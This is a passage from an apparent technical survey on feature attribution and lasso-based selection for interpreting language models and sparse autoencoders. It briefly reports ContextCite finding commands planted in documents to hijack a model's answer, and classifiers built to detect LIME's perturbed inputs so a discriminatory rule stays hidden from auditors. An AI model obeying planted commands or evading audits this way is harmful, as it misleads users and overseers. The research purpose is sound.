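Here s² is the variance, across artificial cases, of the difference between the two products that ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ average, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5 per cent level. The 2 accounts for the separate noise in a repeat run. If the lead is too small, the method calculates how many cases would make a lead of that size significant, generates them, and starts again. If the lead is half the required size, the method needs four times as many cases. The noise-free example above would need about 7,000 cases instead of 1,000.

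With up to 10,000 cases, the first four features for the breast cancer case were the same in all 20 runs. Two other features had almost equal effects, and one was selected fifth in 14 runs and the other in 6. If two effects are exactly equal, no number of cases will separate them, so the user has to set a maximum number of cases.

The gain was larger in a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, or 600 candidate features. Across 50 patients, two five-feature lists from ordinary LIME had an average Jaccard index of 0.34, meaning they shared about half their features. Allowing up to 100,000 cases raised the index to 0.99. The researchers still warned that a linear model with a few features might not approximate such a network well.

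A user who can't run the model that many times can at least measure the instability. Visani and colleagues proposed two indices, both from 0 to 100, calculated from repeated runs on the same case. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. For each feature, the Coefficients Stability Index measures how often two runs that selected it give overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals for its coefficient. They tested both indices on a model of loan defaults, with ten runs and seven features per list. One choice of bandwidth and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, and another gave a different explanation each time.

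Unlike Kuncheva's index, the first index doesn't correct for chance, so lists of seven features drawn at random from 20 candidates would score about 35. The second gives higher scores to wide intervals because they overlap easily. Like other measures of stability, neither shows that an explanation is close to the model, as Visani and colleagues acknowledge.

DLIME, a version of LIME, replaces the random cases with clusters of real training cases near the one to be explained, so it returns the same answer every time. Zhou and colleagues note that it needs access to the training data and enough cases nearby. DLIME also loses the advantage of perturbation, because the features in real cases are still correlated.

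### Inputs the model has never met

Perturbing features independently removes the correlation, but the resulting inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If every training email with "money back" also had "refund", the classifier's score for an email with only "money back" is an extrapolation. That score may still be what the auditor wants to know, for instance if a customer could learn to game the system by changing one phrase. It's less useful for explaining why real emails get the scores they do.

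Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a document that reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If a mask deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The mask has changed the meaning of a sentence it kept, and the regression attributes the effect to the wrong sentence.

The masks also differ greatly from the full document. When each of 98 sentences has an even chance of deletion, a mask nearly always keeps between 39 and 59 of them. The surrogate model therefore describes how the language model behaves when about half the sentences are missing, and the reader has to assume that the description also holds for the complete document. LIME's weights are meant to reduce this gap by giving most of the artificial cases little influence, but that leaves less data for the lasso.

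A dishonest developer can exploit the gap to hide a bias. Zhou and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Dylan Slack and others built classifiers that detect perturbed inputs. Such a classifier can apply a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to any input it detects as artificial. LIME would then consistently report the harmless rule.

### Two passages with the same answer

Even perfectly independent masks leave another problem untouched. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly if a document contains either of two passages, because both state the answer. Let the output be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each passage is present in half of the masks, independently of the other, the best linear fit is

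0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

A second model might need both passages, for example because one names a film's director and the other gives the director's birthplace. Its best fit is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with the same coefficients as the first model's fit.

| Passages kept | Output if either is enough | Linear fit | Output if both are needed | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
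| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

When either passage is enough, the fit predicts that removing one from the full document will lower the output by 0.5, to 0.75, but the output stays at 1. When both are needed, removing one lowers the output by 1. A reader who sees only a list of two passages with equal weights can't tell these cases apart.

The auditor can remove correlation by designing better inputs, but the passages are redundant because of how the model computes its answer, so they stay redundant in any set of masks. With correlated data, the lasso tends to keep one of two near-duplicate features and drop the other. With independent masks and a redundant model, it gives both passages the same coefficient, apart from sampling noise. Each coefficient averages the passage's full effect when the other is missing and its zero effect when the other is present.

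The average therefore depends on the masks. If each passage is present with probability q, each coefficient is 1 − q and the intercept is q². Keeping 90 per cent of passages gives coefficients of 0.1, and keeping 10 per cent gives 0.9. Deleting one passage at a time from the full document gives zero for both. None of these numbers is the importance of a passage, because neither passage has an importance independent of the other.

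More copies shrink each coefficient further. With five passages, any one of which is enough for a correct answer, and masks that keep half of them, each coefficient is only 0.0625. Each passage has a correlation of 0.18 with the output, so a lasso on standardised data with λ = 0.2 would drop all five. The list would be empty even though deleting all five would make a correct answer wrong.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few masks to check the surrogate's predictions before trusting it. This check would reveal the problem in the case with five passages, where the linear fit explains only 16 per cent of the variance. Users might still miss it in the case with two, because the predictions and the true outputs have a rank correlation of 0.82, which many would find reassuring.

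### From single sentences to combinations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their method ContextCite. It predicts the logarithm of the odds that the language model gives its original answer, rather than the probability, because a weighted sum can go below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't. Unlike LIME, it gives every mask the same weight. They found more influential sentences with equal weights than with the weights used in Kernel SHAP, a method related to LIME, especially when there were few masks.

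The tests of ContextCite used 32 to 256 masks and two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets. The documents ranged from news stories averaging 32 sentences to Wikipedia articles averaging 166. The main test deleted the one, three or five sentences with the highest scores and measured how much less likely the original answer became. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on the model's attention weights, on gradients, on similarity of meaning, and on deleting sentences one at a time.

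Since the test is itself a deletion, it is good evidence that the listed sentences affected the answer. It could miss redundant ones.

ContextCite was also good at finding commands hidden in a document to hijack the model's answer, ranking them first more than 95 per cent of the time. In one of the misses, the researchers had planted text in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the planted text, so ContextCite's explanation was correct.

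ContextCite predicted the effect of random deletions less accurately for single words than for sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on more words than sentences, and that words depend more strongly on each other than sentences do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) nevertheless applies the same lasso method to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

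Methods that score each word separately can miss the effect of words in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Such methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the words are positive only as a pair. Two passages can likewise be useful only together.

The natural remedy is to add combinations of passages as candidate features. The interaction between two passages is the average output over the four possible masks, counted as positive when both or neither are present and negative when only one is. It is −0.25 if either passage is enough and +0.25 if both are needed, so its sign separates the two cases that had identical coefficients. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern when a model described a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the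 ball interacted positively, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively because they were partly redundant.

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and eight trillion sets of five, far too many to give a lasso as separate candidates. SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few of these combinations matter. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code rather than at random. Such codes let a receiver repair a garbled message. Each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, and a decoding algorithm uses the pattern to identify the words in that combination.

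On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output on new random masks about 20 per cent better than methods that score features one at a time. Its designers call this "faithfulness", but it measures predictive accuracy on perturbed inputs. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important combination of three sentences was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary.

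In another example, the researchers changed the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a combination of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". In a direct test reported by Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. The model had apparently matched the question to the famous version of the puzzle and answered that instead. Replacing the words with synonyms was a better test than deleting them, because the altered question was still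 a normal one.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten. They noticed that when a combination of features matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model's outputs on random masks, then extracts the important combinations from the trees.

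Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso on four data sets, using the same masks for both. ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 per cent more accurate, and the gap widened as they added masks. The lasso stopped improving because, as in the two-passage example, a weighted sum of single features can't match the outputs however many masks there are.

For a document of 100 sentences, these comparisons used between about 1,300 and 5,300 masks, while ContextCite used 32 to 256. The explanations are also harder to read. Roughly 200 combinations were enough to keep the full accuracy of the trees, but that is far more than the five items on a manager's list. For the auditor, a reasonable compromise is to run the lasso on single phrases, then test interactions only among the phrases it selects. This would show that "refund" and "chargeback" are substitutes, unless one of them was so diluted that the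 lasso had already dropped it.

### Switching off parts of the model

Masks can also switch off parts of the model instead of the input. Bair, Xu and colleagues did this in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). They masked attention heads, the units in each layer of a language model that move information between positions in the text. In signal processing, compressed sensing means recovering a sparse signal from few measurements, often with the lasso.

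Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. For each measurement, the researchers set the outputs of a random group of heads to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 questions. They then used a lasso to predict accuracy from which heads were off, and selected the five heads whose removal appeared to reduce accuracy most. Choosing heads independently at random would have switched some off more often than others by chance, so they balanced the groups to switch every head off about equally often. In most of their comparisons, balancing gave better results with the same number of measurements or fewer.

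Removing the five heads selected for mathematics using 100 measurements lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41 percentage points on average. Its average on four general tests fell by only 1 point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, another language model, the drop in mathematics was about 60 points. A step-by-step search removed the head whose loss lowered accuracy most, tested all the others again and repeated this until five were gone. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 55 points but took 5,120 measurements.

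The list was less stable than these results suggest. Bair and colleagues compared it with the five heads that did the most damage when switched off one at a time. The two lists shared fewer than two heads on average with 100 measurements, and fewer than three with 300. This is because two heads account for most of the damage, 35 points between them, and the other three places go to heads with small effects. As with LIME, the top of the list is much more reliable than the bottom. An earlier study by other researchers had found that the two heads with large effects read the first and second numbers in a sum, which is good support for selecting them.

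The regression assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, and Bair and colleagues treat any interaction between heads as noise. This worked well enough for mathematics. Removing the heads they identified with 300 measurements over the whole model did as much damage as removing those ProxySPEX identified with 500 measurements over only three layers. But ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage, because it normally uses 5,000 measurements for such a search. Butler and colleagues had found that interactions between heads become more important in the later layers, and that accounting for these interactions let them remove more heads than the lasso did without losing accuracy on history questions.

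Redundant heads would be as hard to find as redundant passages. If either of two heads can do a job and each mask switches off a tenth of the heads, each head's coefficient is only a tenth as large as the effect of losing both. A short list of heads with large effects is therefore good evidence about those heads, but weak evidence that the others don't contribute. Bair and colleagues found that the others do contribute. When they kept the selected heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly.

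A large drop in accuracy also doesn't show what a head does. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, tested heads in three language models that seemed to perform a particular computation. Removing them destroyed the behaviour and restoring them brought it back. But when Quirke copied their activity into a different prompt, the computation often didn't transfer.

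## What happens when the candidates are features from a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder could give the auditor thousands of candidate features that nobody had to think of in advance. But it also makes the selected list less certain. Many of these features overlap, so the lasso is again selecting among near-substitutes. The features also depend on the random starting weights of the autoencoder's training run, so another run would produce different candidates.

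### Splitting, absorption and duplicates

A larger dictionary tends to split one concept across several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from restaurant reviews. A dictionary of 16 latents might have one for mentions of price, while a dictionary of 32 might have separate latents for high and low prices.

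Splitting can cause the lasso to leave out an important concept. Suppose a fifth of the emails contain a complaint about a delay, and a latent that fires on exactly those emails has a correlation of 0.4 with the urgency score. At λ = 0.2, the lasso selects it. Now suppose a larger dictionary instead has four latents for different kinds of delay, each firing on a separate quarter of those emails, and the kind of delay doesn't affect the score. Each latent has a correlation of only about 0.18 with the score, so at the same λ the lasso selects none of them.

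In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose every email about a refund also asks for money, so its activation is the sum of a "money" direction and a "refund" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. Two separate latents can reconstruct the activation with values of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct it equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours a refund latent that also represents "asks for money", and the general latent fires only on other requests for money.

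A language model shown the texts that activate the general latent would probably still name it "asks for money". If all requests for money raise the urgency score, the lasso needs both latents to capture the effect. The two latents never fire together, so a search for highly correlated pairs won't find them. If the general latent fires on 12 per cent of emails and the refund latent on 8 per cent, their correlation is about −0.11. Training the autoencoder on more data may not help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of 5 million to 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* and found that larger ones did not consistently reduce absorption.

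Duplicates are latents that point in almost the same direction. How common they are depends on the training method. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost none in dictionaries trained to keep only the largest few entries. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, got 5,564 duplicates among 12,288 latents with an early version of their method, until they added a penalty on similar latents that fire together.

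### A graph of overlapping latents

One exploratory project used the lasso to map overlap among the about 131,000 latents in a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 27B, a Google language model. For each latent, the researcher found the other latents most correlated with it and ran a lasso to predict it from those. The map linked two latents if the lasso selected each as a predictor of the other.

The researcher repeated the procedure on 30 random samples of text. Each time, a control run shuffled every latent's values separately, which destroyed any real relationship between latents.

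| Resamples in which a link appeared | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A link that appeared only once is very weak evidence, since chance alone would produce 96 per cent as many links. Requiring a second appearance cuts the expected share of chance links to about 3.5 per cent. The 302 links found in all 30 resamples joined just 227 latents. Some formed small groups with a clear grammatical theme, such as possessive pronouns or the phrase "has been", and many of the smallest groups looked like duplicates. Across the stable links, a link's strength was only weakly related to how similar the two latents' directions were.

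The figure of 302 understates the overlap, because the control runs produced no links that lasted even ten resamples. Only latents that were already correlated could be linked, so the map would mostly miss absorption. The researcher ran only one shuffled control per resample and drew all the samples from the same collection of web text. The links also describe which latents fire together, but they don't show whether Gemma uses one to compute another.

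### HypotheSAEs

Movva and colleagues built the best-developed method for selecting latents with the lasso. They call it HypotheSAEs, and its purpose is to suggest what in a collection of texts predicts some outcome. It works as follows:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Run a lasso with the latents as candidates and the outcome as the target. Search for a λ that leaves exactly H non-zero coefficients.
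3. Show a language model ten texts that activate a selected latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Do this three times and keep the concept that best matches the latent on 200 sample texts.
4. Have a language model label new texts for each of the H concepts, then regress the outcome on all the labels together.

The last step no longer uses the latents, so it tests the named concepts that a reader will actually see.

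The researchers set H to 20 and tried three data sets. The targets were which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, the star rating of a restaurant review, and the party of a speaker in the US Congress. All three are labels in the data rather than a model's output. The dictionaries had 288, 1,024 and 4,096 latents.

They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam trains a neural network with a narrow layer and names that layer's neurons, BERTopic sorts texts into topics, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose hypotheses from examples. The table gives the number of hypotheses, out of 20, that were statistically significant on new texts:

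| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that mentioned being surprised or shocked, for example, got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. To limit the cost, the researchers gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, a fraction of the reviews and speeches. That limit can't explain the result for headlines, where every method had the full training set and the gap was widest. HypotheSAEs was also much cheaper than NLParam and HypoGeniC. On the speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost about $70. BERTopic took 3 minutes and cost $0.19.

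Redundant concepts can lower the count of significant hypotheses because all 20 concepts are in the same regression. Each coefficient measures what a concept adds once the other 19 are known, so two concepts that overlap closely may both fail the test, even if either would pass easily alone. The threshold is also strict, since Movva and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 tests.

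With 10,000 new reviews, however, even a small separate contribution can be statistically significant. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about reviews are complaints about staff or service. One says the review "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff", and another says it complains about "rude or unprofessional behavior from staff or management". A reader would probably count those two as one finding. The total of 45 significant hypotheses is good evidence that the concepts predict the outcomes, but it overstates the number of distinct ideas.

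The main experiments don't test whether the selected set is stable. A hypothesis that holds up on new texts is a real association, but another training sample or random seed might have produced a different set of 20 hypotheses that held up equally well. This could happen with the speeches. When the researchers asked for 100 hypotheses instead of 20, 33 were significant, so a list of 20 has to leave some out.

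The list can also change at the naming step. Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 latents selected from the reviews, and compared the best-matching names with the worst. Concepts with the best names explained 76 per cent of the variance in star ratings, and those with the worst explained 61 per cent. For one latent, the best-named concept (disputes over bills or refunds) explained 10 per cent of the variance alone, while the worst-named (managers responding to a complaint) explained almost none. An auditor who reran only the naming step could report a different explanation based on the same latents.

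### Adding covariates

Some of the significant hypotheses about Congress are probably not about political views. Republicans were more likely to say "I ask unanimous consent" and to discuss the scheduling of votes. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so these differences may only show which party ran the proceedings.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to handle such cases. The researcher names covariates, such as a speech's topic or year, and the method looks for differences that hold within the groups defined by those covariates. Only the selection step has to change, because the dictionary is fixed before the lasso runs. The paper proposes two versions.

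The first, called demeaned-reweighted-lasso, subtracts each group's average from the latents and from the target, then runs the lasso on what is left. If procedural speeches come mostly from Republicans, that no longer helps predict the party, because the method now compares only speeches of the same kind. It also gives more weight to texts from small groups so that large groups don't dominate the selection.

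Subtracting averages fails if a difference changes direction between groups. If a latent points to Democrats before 2011 and to Republicans afterwards, the two effects can cancel. The second version, interaction-lasso, adds the product of each latent with each covariate as a candidate. With 4,096 latents and three covariates, this adds 12,288 products to the table, most of them zero for almost every text.

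Xu and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of congressional bills in which they had planted known differences between two collections. A language model scored each recovered hypothesis 1 if it matched a planted difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was different. The ordinary lasso's average score fell from 0.56 to 0.39 as the researchers made the relevant topics rarer in one collection, at which point naming random groups of texts scored 0.35. Demeaned-reweighted-lasso stayed between 0.70 and 0.73, close to the score of a language model that saw examples of the true differences. Interaction-lasso did no better than the ordinary lasso in this test, but it was the only method that worked when the differences changed direction.

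Experts also rated hypotheses about real congressional speeches and maths lessons as more useful when they came from covariate-aware selection. But the method corrects only for covariates that someone names, so an analyst who doesn't think of control of the Senate will still get the hypothesis about unanimous consent.

### Ranking latents by persistence

Another response to unstable selection is to run the regression several times and favour the latents that consistently rank highly. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* to find latents worth testing in experiments, such as those that might make a comment at a council meeting seem civil or uncivil. They first rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between the two classes of text. They then fit separate logistic regressions with a lasso penalty to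 the top 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 latents. Each latent's final rank is its median position across the fits.

They give two reasons for not relying on the coefficients from a single fit. The penalty biases the coefficients, and their values depend on how many candidates are in the regression. When latents are correlated, for example, one might rank second among 16 candidates but drop out among 32 because one of the added latents is a slightly better substitute.

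A median can hide this kind of substitution. Suppose one of two near-duplicates ranks first in 60 per cent of the fits and the other ranks first in the remaining 40 per cent. If the lasso drops the lower-ranked one each time, the first has a median rank of 1, the same as a latent that always came first, and the second has a median rank near the bottom. The ranking also tests only whether a latent survives a change of settings on the same labelled texts. New comments might give a different order, as they might with stability selection on a single data set.

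Feldman and colleagues use the ranking to suggest candidates, then pick by hand the persistent latents whose descriptions fit the subject. This is reasonable for planning an experiment, but it would be a poor way to produce a neutral explanation, because latents that look irrelevant are the ones most likely to reveal a spurious correlation.

### Does another training run give the same dictionary?

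The dictionary, which has been treated as fixed so far, can change with the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their latents.

Later results vary widely with the settings. Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if each of the other two autoencoders had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). After a billion tokens of training, 64 per cent of latents were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 active at a time, 56 per cent when it kept 128 active, and only 3 per cent when it kept 256 active. With 256 active, most latents never fired, but only about 16 per cent of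 those that did were stable.

Even 64 per cent is low for someone who wants to reproduce a short list. If the auditor's five selected latents were typical and independent of each other, the chance that all five had counterparts in both other dictionaries would be only about 11 per cent. Selected latents may, however, be more stable than average.

An auditor can partly predict from a single training run which latents will reappear in others. Lim and colleagues calculated six statistics for each latent from one run, such as how often it fires and how much reconstruction worsens without it. Given one stable and one unstable latent, a classifier using all six ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time. The best single statistic, at 82 per cent, was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Firing frequency was much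 less useful, at 61 per cent.

Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because an isolated direction seemed like one that every run would have to find. Crowded regions might contain concepts important enough for every run to learn, or a latent in a crowded region might simply be more likely to have something nearby in another dictionary. The evidence favours the first explanation. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latents had correlations of 0.03 or less. A latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary was just as weakly correlated with it, so two latents with similar directions need not be substitutes in a regression.

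These numbers may be optimistic, because all the runs saw the data in the same order. The classifier also did worse than guessing when Lim and colleagues moved it from Pythia-70M to GPT-2 small. It reached 77 per cent after they restandardised the statistics.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on part of a dataset with one trained on all 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was close to that of the full-data version. But for one common type of autoencoder, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched a latent in the full-data dictionary. The share rose to 17 per cent with 25 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28 to 47 per cent. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, since the dictionaries perform about equally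 well but contain different features. It is a particular concern for HypotheSAEs, which used only about 14,000 headlines in one case, although its dictionaries are also far smaller.

Choi and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to the encoder. A standard encoder estimates all the latent values in one quick pass, and solving for the best values separately for each input gives a better answer. Their method, ConSDL, does that throughout training:

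1. For each activation, run a lasso with the current dictionary's directions as candidates and no negative coefficients.
2. Refit the selected coefficients without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. Update the dictionary to improve the reconstruction, with a further penalty on similar directions that are active for the same input.

On artificial data with a known dictionary, ConSDL recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including some where standard autoencoders failed. On two image models and two language models, the matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and the matched latents' values had a correlation of 0.78. The similarity was 18 per cent higher than the average for six existing methods, but only 2 per cent higher than the best existing score. The correlation was 36 per cent higher than the average and 13 per cent higher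 than the best. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and the researchers tested it only on small models.

A more consistent dictionary can also make selection with the lasso harder. In one image model, a ConSDL dictionary of 3,072 latents had a single latent for golden retrievers. A dictionary of 12,288 had six related latents, for things like fur, tails and puppies, which fired on some of the same images. Even if every training run produced the same candidates, the lasso could select a different one of the six for each sample.

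### The bias towards simple correlates

A latent can return in every run and still represent something more superficial than its name suggests. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparsity makes this likely for complex behaviour such as reasoning. Text that contains reasoning often includes a simple cue, such as the word "wait", while the reasoning itself varies from one text to the next. They model an activation as

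h = a × (cue direction) + b × (a random mixture of many other directions)

The sparse code then minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of absolute values. When all the directions are at right angles, this soft-thresholds each one at λ/2. (It is λ/2 because this squared error has no ½ in front.)

Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue's value shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64 per cent of its squared size. The variable part has the same total size on average, but it is spread over 100 directions, each with a typical value of 0.1. About 5 per cent of them exceed the threshold of 0.2, and together they keep about 1 per cent of the variable part's squared size. The code therefore preserves the cue and loses nearly everything else, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions. The split concept in the auditor's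 regression was lost in the same way, because each of its four parts was too weak to pass the threshold.

The model is deliberately simple, and describes how a fixed dictionary encodes an activation rather than how training builds the dictionary. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested real latents, in 22 combinations of model, layer and data. In each combination, they chose the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text. For each latent, they took a few of the words or phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text in several ways. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents became noticeably more active.

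That range includes small effects, and each latent's result came from whichever way of inserting the words worked best. In each of the 14 main combinations, only between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect.

The researchers then examined 248 latents that the inserted words had not affected. A language model guessed what each latent responded to and had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the latent, and it reworded reasoning so that the latent nearly stopped firing. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

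A latent could fail this test and still be useful and have a mostly accurate name, since a determined search might find exceptions for almost any latent. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, none of which would pass alone. Still, the results are a reason not to name a latent "reasoning" just because it fires more on reasoning text. They also apply to the lasso, even though the researchers selected latents one at a time. The lasso's path starts with the latent most correlated with the target, which would often be a latent for one of these cues.

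### The dispute over usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are worth using. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues defend them but first set out the evidence against them. Subhash Kantamneni and others tested 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations. Zhengxuan Wu and others tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, detected them better. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than latents at making a model's output express a concept. In response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

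Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept someone already has in mind. If the auditor wants to know whether an email is angry, there are better tools than a dictionary of latents, because the latents are computed from the activations and can't contain any information that the activations lack. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when the auditor has to find the concept, as in "what makes this classifier give high scores?" If the answer is sarcasm, the auditor couldn't discover that from a classifier for anger.

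Besides HypotheSAEs, their main example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. When the model had finished a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before starting the second line, and interventions confirmed it. Few people would have thought to test for that feature in advance.

Others may accept the distinction and still think sparse autoencoders deserve less attention, because many of the most important problems involve known concepts. Peng and colleagues mention this view and note that newer methods are making latents more competitive on those problems. The same five researchers developed HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in the argument.

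Their best point is that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, the analyst can label the texts for that concept directly and stop using the latent. If the suggestion was wrong, the labels will usually fail to predict the target. HypotheSAEs tested its 60 hypotheses this way, and 15 failed.

Relabelling can't recover a concept that the dictionary split into pieces too weak for the lasso to select. A wrong name can also pass relabelling if it describes something that often occurs with what the latent detects. Suppose the email classifier gives high scores to messages containing the word "therefore", and the lasso selects a latent that fires on that word. A language model, given the texts, names the latent "gives a reasoned argument". People who argue carefully write "therefore" more often, so labels for reasoned argument will predict the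 score on new emails, and the hypothesis will pass.

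## Does a selected feature show what the model uses?

The auditor could expose the mistake about reasoned argument by editing two emails. Adding "therefore" to a rambling complaint would raise its score, and deleting it from a careful one would lower it, although neither edit changes how well the customer argues. A lasso fitted to unedited emails shows only that a feature helps predict a target, and concluding that the model uses the feature requires several further assumptions.

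### From selected to used

The regression's target has to be something the model does. Enkhbayar's test of sentiment latents instead used a label in the data. A target that mixes the model's output with a label, such as whether the model answers a question wrongly, is easier to misread. Errors depend on the question as well as the model, so a feature that detects obscure topics could predict errors well without causing any.

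Even with the right target, the selected feature may be a proxy for the true cause, and this is hardest to rule out when the true cause is not among the candidates. The lasso at λ = 0.2 left out "money back" when "refund" was also in the table. Without "refund" in the table, the lasso would have given "money back" a coefficient of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Collecting more emails wouldn't help, because nothing else in the table could account for the correlation.

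A nonlinear model can also use features that the lasso drops. Suppose exclamation marks raise the score of a complaint and lower the score of a thank-you note by the same amount. If the two kinds of email are equally common and have similar numbers of exclamation marks, their number has no overall correlation with the score. The lasso then gives exclamation marks a coefficient of zero, even though they change the score of every email that contains them.

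### Removing, keeping and swapping

The auditor can test these assumptions by removing the selected features to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by removing everything else to see whether it remains. The auditor can also replace a selected feature with a correlated one, such as changing "refund" to "money back" in the same email. If the score falls as much as it does when the auditor deletes "refund", the classifier responds to that word. If the score hardly changes, the classifier responds to both phrases or to something they share.

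Researchers can ablate a feature inside a network by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over the data. The average usually disrupts the network less, because a unit that normally stays near 5 may never have been at zero. To compare a selected feature with a correlated alternative, researchers ablate each one while leaving the other alone. If only ablating the alternative changes the model's output, the selected feature was a proxy.

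A drop in performance after an ablation is weak evidence that the model uses the removed part, because a network works less well after losing almost any large part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore compares each ablation with a control that removes the same number of components of each type, chosen at random. Removing a feature the model uses may also cause no drop, because another feature may do the same job. For example, if two passages contain the same answer, the model may still find it after one is removed.

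### Faithfulness and completeness scores

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turn the first two tests into scores. They apply them to circuits, which are sets of network components, and the links between them, that together produce some behaviour. Let m measure the behaviour, such as how strongly a language model prefers the right form of a verb to the wrong one. Then

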